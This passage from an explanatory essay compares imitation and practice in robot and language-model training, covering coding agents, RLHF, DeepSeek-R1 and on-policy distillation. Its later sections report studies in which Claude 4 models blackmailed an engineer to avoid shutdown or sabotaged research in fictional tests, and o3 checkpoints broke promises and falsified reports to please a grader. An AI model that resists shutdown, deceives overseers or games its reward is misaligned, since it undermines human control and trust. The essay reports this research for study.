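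The robot also made sensible choices about how to learn. It misread the movements of one of the two placing teachers and seldom copied them, but it used that teacher's results as goals as often as the other's. It learned throwing mostly by itself, and it spent a steadily growing share of its time practising alone. A robot like this might ask its owner for demonstrations mainly at the beginning and for difficult tasks.

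Both experiments ran in simulation, and in the second the teachers were programs and the costs were arbitrary. On a real robot, 5,000 attempts at Cowling's pace would take 69 hours. The method also suits goals that a computer can describe with a few numbers, such as a point on the water. Every possible way of tidying a kitchen is much harder to describe in a few numbers, and it is also much harder to measure how close an attempt came.

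### Can more tasks mean less practice for each?

If a robot practises each task separately, practice time grows in proportion to the number of tasks, just as the number of demonstrations did. But in practising each task, the robot also learns something about how its own body moves, and it can reuse that knowledge on other tasks.

Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Tasks, Not Samples*, separate what a robot must learn about physics from what it must learn about each goal. Let $D$ be the amount of experience needed to predict the results of its actions, and $R$ the amount needed to learn one task's reward. Then $K$ tasks require:

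$$K(D+R) \quad\text{if learned separately}$$

$$D+KR \quad\text{if the robot learns the physics once}$$

Suppose $D$ is 900,000 steps and $R$ is 100,000. Nine tasks take 9 million steps if learned separately, but 1.8 million if learned together, because $D$ is then needed only once. That reduces the experience needed per task from a million steps to 200,000. The argument for sharing $D$ is that turning left has the same physical effect in two tasks, even if one requires turning left where the other requires turning right. Those opposite requirements would create conflicting gradients for a shared policy.

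EZ-M learns to predict what will happen after each possible action and uses these predictions to search for a good action. Its developers tested it on a simulated humanoid, with tasks such as standing, walking, running, climbing stairs and crawling. They trained it on one task at a time, on groups of four, and on nine together, using the same total number of steps in each run. Average performance on the eight tasks they compared rose with each increase in the number of tasks trained together. If the nine tasks shared the steps equally, each got only a ninth as much practice as when it was trained alone.

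EZ-M also performed better overall than a competing system with about 60 times as many adjustable numbers. It did less well on difficult sitting tasks, perhaps because contact between parts of the body is hard to predict.

The formula overstates the likely saving. It assumes that a policy trained without such predictions shares nothing useful between tasks, but Barreiros and colleagues found clear benefits from shared training. It also counts only the robot's own movement. A robot that has learned how its arms move has not learned how a towel folds or when a plug will stick, so household tasks may have less physics in common than walking and running do. Liu and colleagues expect less benefit for robots with different bodies.

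### Coding agents that practise in simulation

Simulated practice avoids broken equipment and manual resets, but somebody has to build the simulation. Lorica (2026), in *I changed my mind about world models*, describes this as labour-intensive, along with assembling the software for recognising objects, grasping them and recovering from mistakes. An earlier system, described in MIT's *Precision home robots learn with real-to-sim-to-real*, practised in simulated copies of real rooms but still needed a few human demonstrations and up to three days of computing.

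In 2026 researchers began to give much of this work to coding agents, which are language models that write, run and correct programs. Xie, Chen and Goldberg (2026) tested one in *Revisiting the "Push-T" Robot Manipulation Task with Agentic Robotics*. In this task, a standard one for cloned policies, a robot pushes a T-shaped block into a target position using a single point of contact. The agent, Claude Code running Fable 5, found a simulation of the task online and experimented with it to learn how the block moves. It then wrote an ordinary program to push the block, without using any demonstrations.

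The program succeeded in every attempt and used half as many steps as the best diffusion policy trained on 200 human demonstrations. The agent then solved the same task for every letter of the alphabet. This shows that demonstrations are unnecessary when the physics is simple and the agent can test its ideas freely. But the tests were in simulation, and the comparison may favour the program if it had the block's exact position while the diffusion policy worked from images.

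*Agentic simulation shifts the robotics data bottleneck* (O'Shei, 2026) discusses an IEEE Spectrum article on work by Chen, Xie and others in which coding agents also build the simulations and write the rewards. In one example, an arm has to drop a syringe into a disposal box, and an agent can vary the box and rewrite the reward when the arm fails. O'Shei argues that this replaces the problem of collecting data with the problems of evaluating policies and transferring them to real robots. A policy may rely on the simulation's assumptions about friction or sensor noise, which may be wrong for a real robot.

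A test at the University of California, Berkeley, shows how moving from simulation to a real robot can go wrong and how an agent can respond. 张 (2026) describes the test in *减少对海量训练数据和人工编程的依赖，AI智能体让机器人快速掌握新技能*, an article in China's *Science and Technology Daily*. The task was to wipe ink off a metal rod with a sponge. The researchers gave OpenAI's Astra model a video of a real robot doing this and access to a simulator. In less than an hour, the model built a simulation that even reproduced how the sponge changes shape when pressed.

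The agents then built a control program from separate skills, such as finding an object and planning a grasp, and tested it repeatedly under different conditions. The program worked on the real robot, but in one test the robot knocked the rod over because the system had misjudged the rod's weight. The researchers gave the agents the video of this failure, and the agents corrected the simulation and the program before another test.

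This speed could make it worthwhile to generate demonstrations in simulation for many more tasks. In the earlier illustration, MimicGen saved work only if a person needed less than about 6.3 hours to prepare each task's simulation. An agent might be able to do most of that preparation in an hour while the person does something else. The wiping task still began with a video of the job, though one video is much less than 200 demonstrations.

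Ambi Robotics, which makes parcel-sorting robots, has already used the method commercially to analyse sorting data and update its robots' behaviour. In tests, each robot sorted more than 15,000 extra parcels a year. About 30% of the company's robots in the United States now have the update. These robots were already sorting parcels, so the result shows that agents can improve how robots do a known job, but does not show that agents can teach them a new one.

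*PyRUA-Dex* (2026) applies a similar approach to two-handed tasks. Eight agents explore a task in simulation, each with its own arrangement of objects, and share what they learn. The result is a fixed program that runs on the real robot without a language model. This should avoid the delays and cost of the BEHAVIOR experiments, where GPT-6 Astra controlled every movement.

Agents can also run the practice on physical robots, which avoids errors in the simulation. *ENPIRE*, from NVIDIA, lets coding agents repeatedly reset the scene, run the policy, check the result and improve the policy. According to The Decoder's *Nvidia research shows robots that train themselves through AI coding agents*, the robots reached up to 99% success on tasks such as Push-T, sorting pins into a box and cutting a cable tie. They also learned to insert pins with complete success, and did so faster than with a comparable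 method that involved a person.

| Task | Time to full success, one agent | Time to full success, eight agents |
|---|---|---|
| Push-T | About 5 hours | About 2 hours |
| Pin insertion | Over 90 minutes | About 40 minutes |

More agents save waiting time but increase the total work. If all eight agents worked throughout, Push-T took 16 agent-hours instead of 5. Whether this is worthwhile depends on the price of robots and computing. The robot also has to be able to reset the task. It can push a block back to the start, but it can't rejoin a cut cable tie, so someone has to supply new ones.

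### What people still have to do

Practice still requires someone to decide what counts as success. If the reward for the wiping task depends on how little ink the camera detects, the robot could earn it without wiping by turning the dirty side of the rod away. Language models sometimes get high rewards without doing the task in a similar way. A demonstration of wiping doesn't have this weakness, although it may leave other parts of the goal unclear.

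Software can take over much of the routine judging once the goal is clear. In an experiment reported in MIT's *AI agents create virtual playgrounds to help robots get crucial training data*, a model assessed a robot's attempts at chores in 100 simulated spaces. People agreed with its assessments more than 99% of the time. The remaining errors could matter during practice, because a robot may learn to repeat whatever the model wrongly marks as a success.

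The more reliable a finished policy is, the more attempts it takes to check. To be 95% confident that a robot fails less than 1% of the time, a tester needs about 300 attempts without a failure. At Cowling's pace, that takes about 4.2 hours per task, or 4,200 hours for 1,000 tasks. Recording 200 demonstrations of each task took 6,700 hours, so testing alone could take well over half the time that practice was meant to save. Agents can do the early tests in simulation, but someone still has to confirm the result on a real robot.

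Rare and dangerous situations are harder to practise, because a robot cannot learn by trial and error what happens when it hands a child a knife. A simulation can include such cases only if a person or an agent thinks of them, and current models may overlook them. In deliberately difficult tests in *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026), the small model Claude Haiku 5.5 controlled a simulated robot and brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 runs. Ordinary demonstrations rarely cover these situations either, so people have to specify them separately and decide what the robot must never do.

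## Do language models face the same limits?

A language model needs far fewer purpose-made demonstrations per task than a robot does, but copying still goes wrong in some of the same ways. Developers often train a model on answers that people have written, which they call *supervised fine-tuning*. This is behavioural cloning, where the observation is the user's request plus the answer so far, and the action is the next token. The loss is $-\log \pi_\theta(a \mid o)$, as for many robot policies. If a person answers "What is the capital of Australia?" with "Canberra", training makes that word more likely after that question.

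Developers apply cloning to a model that has already learned to predict the next token in a vast amount of existing text. This pretraining is also a kind of cloning, and everyone who wrote the text is a teacher. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a report by the company DeepSeek, describes a model pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens from web pages and e-books. Hardly any of the writers were trying to teach a machine, so nobody had to pay them for demonstrations.

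Language models also avoid two problems that robots face. The model and its teacher both produce text, so the model doesn't have to adapt the teacher's movements to a different body. The model chooses each token from a fixed list, so Simchowitz and colleagues' exponential result for continuous actions doesn't apply. In the text-generation experiments in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024), the length of the text made little difference to how well the learner did.

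Distribution shift remains a problem, however. The overview *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the model trains on its teacher's text but later has to continue its own, which may contain mistakes. Suppose it writes "7 × 8 = 54" halfway through a calculation. Textbooks rarely print a wrong line and then correct it, so the model has seen few examples of how to correct a mistake. DeepSeek similarly notes that human-written solutions often leave out the steps where the writer reflects and checks. Robot demonstrations lack recoveries from mistakes for much the same reason.

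### From writing answers to judging them

InstructGPT, which OpenAI described in early 2022, shows how much human work it took to turn a pretrained model into one that follows instructions. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, started with GPT-3 and hired about 40 contractors. The training had three steps:

1. The contractors wrote answers to about 13,000 requests, and the computer fine-tuned GPT-3 on them.
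2. For about 33,000 requests, they ranked between four and nine answers, most of them written by the fine-tuned models. A second network, the *reward model*, learned to predict their preferences.
3. The fine-tuned model practised on 31,000 requests that came with no human answers or rankings, using the reward model's score as its reward.

Write $r(x,y)$ for the reward model's score for answer $y$ to request $x$. If a contractor preferred $y_w$ to $y_l$, the loss is:

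$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

The function $\sigma$ turns the difference between two scores into a probability. If one answer scores two points higher than another, the model predicts that a person would prefer it 88% of the time.

Ranking four answers gives six pairs to learn from, and ranking nine gives 36. The 33,000 rankings therefore contained roughly 200,000 to 1.2 million comparisons. These carried less information than the same number of separate judgements, because each answer appears in several pairs. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all the pairs together as if they were independent, the reward model overfitted after one pass through the data.

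Judging an answer often takes less time than writing one. Most people can tell which of two summaries is clearer, even if writing a good one would take them a long time. Suppose an answer takes 20 minutes to write and a set of answers takes 10 minutes to rank. The 13,000 answers would then take about 4,300 hours and the 33,000 rankings 5,500. The rankings take longer, but the reward model trained on them can then score any number of new answers without further human work. The rankings also cover answers the language model generated, so, like DAgger's labels, they provide feedback on its own mistakes. However, they are not fully consistent, as contractors agreed with each other on only about 73% of comparisons.

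In tests, contractors preferred the model trained on human-written answers over GPT-3, and liked it better still after reinforcement learning. They chose the largest InstructGPT's answers over GPT-3's 85% of the time. They even preferred the InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to GPT-3 with 175 billion.

These figures don't fit the cost formula for robots, because the contractors' answers covered stories, summaries, brainstorming and many other tasks, with no fixed number per task. InstructGPT could also follow some instructions about computer code or in languages other than English, though both were very rare in its fine-tuning data. Pretraining had already given it most of these abilities, and the written answers mainly taught it to use them on request.

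The range of examples mattered more than their number. Ouyang and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-3 on about a million examples from FLAN, a collection of public language tasks. This model did slightly worse on requests from OpenAI's customers than the model trained on the contractors' 13,000 answers. FLAN is weighted towards tasks that are easy to mark, such as classification, while customers mostly wanted open-ended writing.

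Loss on held-out data predicted performance as poorly as it did for robots. It began to rise after one pass through the written answers, but people preferred the answers the model gave after further passes.

### Copying the style without the ability

A stronger model can supply demonstrations more cheaply than people can. After ChatGPT appeared, several groups fine-tuned small open models on its answers and reported that these models nearly matched it. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues tested this claim in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), using models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters and up to 150 million tokens of imitation data, much of it from conversations that users had posted online.

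Human raters judged about 70% of the best copy's answers to be as good as ChatGPT's or better. But on tests of factual knowledge, coding and problem solving, the copies did no better than the models they had started from, and sometimes worse. In one example, ChatGPT and a copy both answered a technical question with an overview, a list of differences and a summary, but ChatGPT's answer was mostly correct and the copy's was completely wrong.

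A model can quickly learn ChatGPT's confident, well-organised style because every example shows it, but a particular fact may appear in only one example or in none. Raters without specialist knowledge noticed the style and missed the errors, so the usual check on quality did not reveal that the training had failed.

Copying worked much better for a narrow purpose. Gudibande and colleagues had ChatGPT generate 6,000 questions and answers like those in a test of facts from Wikipedia. A model trained on these came close to ChatGPT's accuracy on that test. Starting with a larger model helped far more than adding general imitation data.

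The study is from 2023 and used small models, so it doesn't prove that broad copying must fail. DeepSeek later trained smaller models on examples generated with the help of its reasoning model R1, and they did better than their original instruction-tuned versions. Those examples contained worked reasoning, whereas ordinary chat answers often give only the conclusion. But a more detailed example isn't always better. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes research in which small models gained more from short reasoning examples by smaller teachers than from long ones.

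### Learning to state facts it doesn't know

Language models can also have problems when the teacher knows more than the learner. Suppose a contractor who has studied an obscure poet writes that the poet was born in 1843, but the model's earlier training data never mentioned her. The model can only lower its loss by giving a high probability to a date it has no grounds for. It may learn the date, but it may also learn to answer such questions by confidently naming a year.

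*Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024) tested this by varying how many of the fine-tuning examples contained facts that were new to the model. The model learned these examples much more slowly than those consistent with facts it had already learned. As it learned the new facts, its tendency to state falsehoods rose in proportion. This suggests that developers should teach facts mainly through pretraining and use fine-tuning to teach the model how to apply them.

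The training examples may also influence how a model responds to questions it can't answer correctly. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) describes earlier work in which models responded to unfamiliar questions in the same way as the training answers to other unfamiliar questions. If those training answers say "I don't know", the model may learn to say so too. But to write them, someone has to find out which questions the model can't answer correctly, and a person can't do that by writing answers alone.

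### Reasoning without demonstrations

DeepSeek-R1-Zero, released in January 2025, learned reasoning from practice instead of worked examples. DeepSeek gave its pretrained model questions in mathematics, programming, science and logic whose answers a computer could mark. The reward depended only on whether the final answer was correct and whether the model had put its reasoning in the required format.

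For each question, the model wrote 16 answers. With $r_i$ as the reward for answer $i$, training used the advantage:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation}(r)}$$

Suppose all 16 answers have the right format and four are correct. Each correct answer then has an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6, so training makes the reasoning in the correct answers more likely. If all 16 are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

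The starting model therefore had to get some answers right. On AIME 2024, an American mathematics contest, it solved 15.6% of the problems before practice and 77.9% afterwards. Taking the most common of several answers to each problem raised the score to 86.7%. During training, without being shown how, the model began to write longer solutions, check its work and revisit steps that looked wrong.

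Human examples still helped. DeepSeek acknowledges that the pretraining text contained a lot of mathematics and code, including worked reasoning, and that this let the model produce plausible attempts. The model also generated about 5.3 million answers during practice, slightly more than the number of games AlphaGo Zero played in three days.

R1-Zero also had faults that the reward didn't penalise. Its reasoning was hard to read, it mixed English and Chinese, and it was weak at writing and general questions. DeepSeek therefore added examples to the training of the next model, R1. The team began with several thousand of R1-Zero's correct solutions. Annotators rewrote some of them in a more natural style, a language model rewrote more in the same way, and people checked the results. The table shows scores at each stage. IF-Eval tests whether a model follows instructions exactly, and AlpacaEval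 compares its answers with another model's.

| Stage | AIME 2024 | IF-Eval | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero, practice only | 77.9 | 46.6 | 24.7 |
| New start from the rewritten examples | 59.0 | 71.7 | 50.1 |
| After practice on reasoning | 74.0 | 72.0 | 55.8 |
| After fine-tuning on broader examples | 78.1 | 78.1 | 62.1 |
| R1, after final practice | 79.8 | 83.3 | 87.6 |

The examples taught the model to follow instructions but did not give it R1-Zero's full reasoning ability, which it had to build through practice. The finished R1 scored 78.8 on a Chinese mathematics olympiad, still below R1-Zero's 88.1.

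Practice also works only where the reward is reliable. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because they were hard to mark automatically. For tasks such as writing, it used human annotation to create examples and limited reinforcement learning to a few hundred steps, because with longer practice the model learned to score highly on the reward model without giving better answers. Human-written examples are therefore most useful where a good answer is hard to define, which is also why many robotics teams use demonstrations.

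### A stronger model that grades the learner's own words

*On-policy distillation* works much like DAgger, with another model in place of the human teacher. "On-policy" means that the learner trains on text it has written itself. Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* (2025) names DAgger as an inspiration and compares three methods:

| Method | Who writes the text | How often feedback comes |
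|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | The teacher | At every token |
| Reinforcement learning | The learner | Usually once, at the end |
| On-policy distillation | The learner | At every token |

The learner writes an answer, and the teacher model calculates how likely it would have been to choose each token at that point. With $\pi_T$ as the teacher, $\pi_\theta$ as the learner and $y_t$ as the token, the reward is:

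$$r_t = \log \pi_T(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Suppose the learner writes "54" after "7 × 8 =", which it had a 60% chance of doing and the teacher a 1% chance. The reward is −4.1. If the learner then writes "Wait", which it had a 5% chance of doing and the teacher a 40% chance, the reward is +2.1. The rewards therefore discourage the mistake and encourage going back to correct it, without any person labelling the text.

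This can take much less computing time than reinforcement learning. McKay, in *Thinking Machines Claims 30x Cost Cut for Training AI Models*, reports that a model reached 70% on AIME 2024 with 1,800 hours of processor time instead of 17,920. Li, Zuo and colleagues (2026) report in *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* that the developers of several large models, including Qwen3, MiMo and GLM-5, have adopted the method.

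But someone has to train the teacher first, and a perfect learner would only match it. *Extremely Sparse Supervision Incentivizes Reasoning Ability* (2026) notes that the policy that maximises this reward is the teacher. A better teacher also doesn't guarantee a better learner. Li, Zuo and colleagues took a small model that had improved through reinforcement learning and distilled its earlier version back into it, which erased almost all of its gains. They then tried a larger teacher from the same family as the earlier version. Although this teacher scored slightly higher than the learner, the learner got worse in almost exactly the same way.

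They conclude that the teacher must have abilities the learner lacks, and that the two must reason in similar enough styles. When the styles differed too much, it helped to first train the learner on the teacher's own answers, which is ordinary cloning.

The method also has trouble with long tasks, where the teacher's scores become less reliable as the text grows. One explanation is compounding error, in which the learner's mistakes lead to situations the teacher can no longer handle. *Capable Teacher, Myopic Scorer* (2026) tested this by letting the teacher take over from the learner late in a task, at points where the two disagreed most. In every environment, the teacher did better from there than the learner had. The teacher could still recover from the learner's mistakes, but its scores for single tokens evidently didn't teach the learner to do the same.

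### Teaching reasons as well as actions

Developers also use examples to teach a model how to behave. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied this at the AI company Anthropic, after its Claude 4 models had sometimes behaved badly in fictional tests. In one test, the model learns that an engineer who plans to shut it down is having an affair, and it can use this to blackmail him. In the others, it can sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

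The obvious remedy was to train the model on similar scenes in which an AI resists the temptation. The table shows how often, on average, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved after training on different examples.

| Added examples | Tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| An AI behaves well in scenes like the tests | 30 million | 15% |
| In similar scenes, the AI also discusses its values | About 30 million | 3% |
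| More examples of that kind | 85 million | 1% |
| The AI advises a person who faces an ethical dilemma | 3 million | About 1% |

Examples of good behaviour alone had little effect, even though each one showed an AI doing the right thing in a situation much like the test. Adding the reasons for the behaviour made a large difference. Examples of an AI giving advice worked as well with about one twenty-eighth of the data, even though the dilemma in them was the user's and not the AI's.

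Kutasov and colleagues then ran a separate automated audit that covered a wider range of bad behaviour. Training on scenes like the tests didn't improve the audit results, and the model trained on advice did best overall. A developer who looked only at the original tests could therefore have thought the problem was solved.

People wrote very little of this data. Claude generated the scenes and answers, then rewrote the advice to fit its constitution, Anthropic's written account of how the model should behave. Without the rewriting, the misbehaviour rate was 19% instead of about 1%. The quality of the demonstrations mattered greatly, but people influenced it mainly by writing principles.

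Anthropic also trained models on documents about the constitution and stories about AIs that behave well. In one experiment, the two together reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, and the improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning. Documents also taught the constitution's content better than question-and-answer examples did, which fits the idea that fine-tuning on answers is a poor way to teach new facts.

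Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, offer a possible explanation for why reasons matter. They gave two models different documents about the intended values, then fine-tuned both on identical examples, and the models learned different values. An example of good behaviour fits several possible motives, just as a demonstration of moving a cup fits several possible goals.

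Kutasov and colleagues caution that they worked mainly with Anthropic's small and medium-sized models. Their tests also cover only some of the ways a model could misbehave. The researchers don't expect these methods to stop a model from exploiting faulty rewards.

### Learning to please the grader

With reinforcement learning, a model can do better than its examples, but it may also learn to pursue the reward for its own sake. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, looked for this in versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in one reinforcement learning run, which focused on capabilities and included no safety training.

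Whether a model is trying to help the user or to please the program that grades it is usually hard to tell, because both lead to the same answer. Højmark and colleagues separated the two by fine-tuning two copies of a model on invented documents to change what each believed. In the first copy's documents, the grader rewards finishing the task at any cost, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The second copy's documents reversed these roles. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and either keep the promise or break it to finish the job.

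| Version of o3 | Broke promise, believing the grader rewards completion | Broke promise, believing the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The later version's honesty depended far more on which behaviour seemed likely to earn a reward. A second test, on falsifying reports, gave a similar result. The researchers also tested harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. On average across 14 sets of coding tasks, the later versions sided more with the grader, but on some sets the increase was small or uncertain. The models' preferences between users, leadership and a fictional EU law changed much less, so the later versions had not simply become more responsive to authority in general.

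Some of the behaviour appeared without any invented documents. The shorter account, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, describes a case where a user asked for a random odd number, but the model answered "4" after a stray note mentioned a grader that rewarded even ones.

These versions are not the o3 that OpenAI released, and the study followed only one training run. But it also found a similar effect in an open model that other researchers had trained to cheat on its tests. On one coding style choice, that model's average shift towards the grader's preference rose from 33 to 86 percentage points.

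### Is copying people the safer course?

These results give some reason to prefer copying. A model trained only to imitate people isn't directly rewarded for guessing what a grader wants. Developers can also read the examples before training and remove bad ones, but they can't easily foresee what a model will discover through practice. The o3 results fit this view, since the preference for the grader grew with reinforcement learning. But even the early version came from the reinforcement-learning run, so the comparison doesn't show how a model trained only by imitation would behave.

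But people are not always good examples. Kutasov and colleagues think Claude 4's blackmail came mainly from its pretraining text, including science fiction about dangerous AI. Its safety training hadn't covered situations where it used tools, so it continued the scene as such a story might. In their experiments, reinforcement learning aimed at harmless behaviour reduced the problem further. Reinforcement learning can therefore make a model safer if the reward matches what its developers want.

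Copying can also produce a model that tries to please its grader. To check their method, Højmark and colleagues fine-tuned an open model on examples of an AI serving its grader's wishes, and the model learned to favour the grader. Such examples could enter ordinary training data by accident. DeepSeek found that its web text contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, so a model trained on text from the internet copies other models as well as people.

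The choice of training method also affects what a model can do. A model trained only to imitate human solutions might never have learned to reason as well as R1-Zero. This makes it hard to compare the safety of the two methods fairly, because the test would ideally use two equally capable models, one trained only on human examples and the other through practice.

Developers can also combine the two, as Ouyang and colleagues did with InstructGPT. During practice, they subtracted a penalty from the reward model's score:

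$$r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi_{\text{practised}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{copied}}(y \mid x)}$$

If practice has made an answer 100 times as likely as it was after copying, the penalty is $4.6\beta$. A large $\beta$ keeps the model close to its human examples, which limits how much it can exploit the reward but also how much it can improve on its teachers. The penalty does not protect against bad habits that the model learned by copying.
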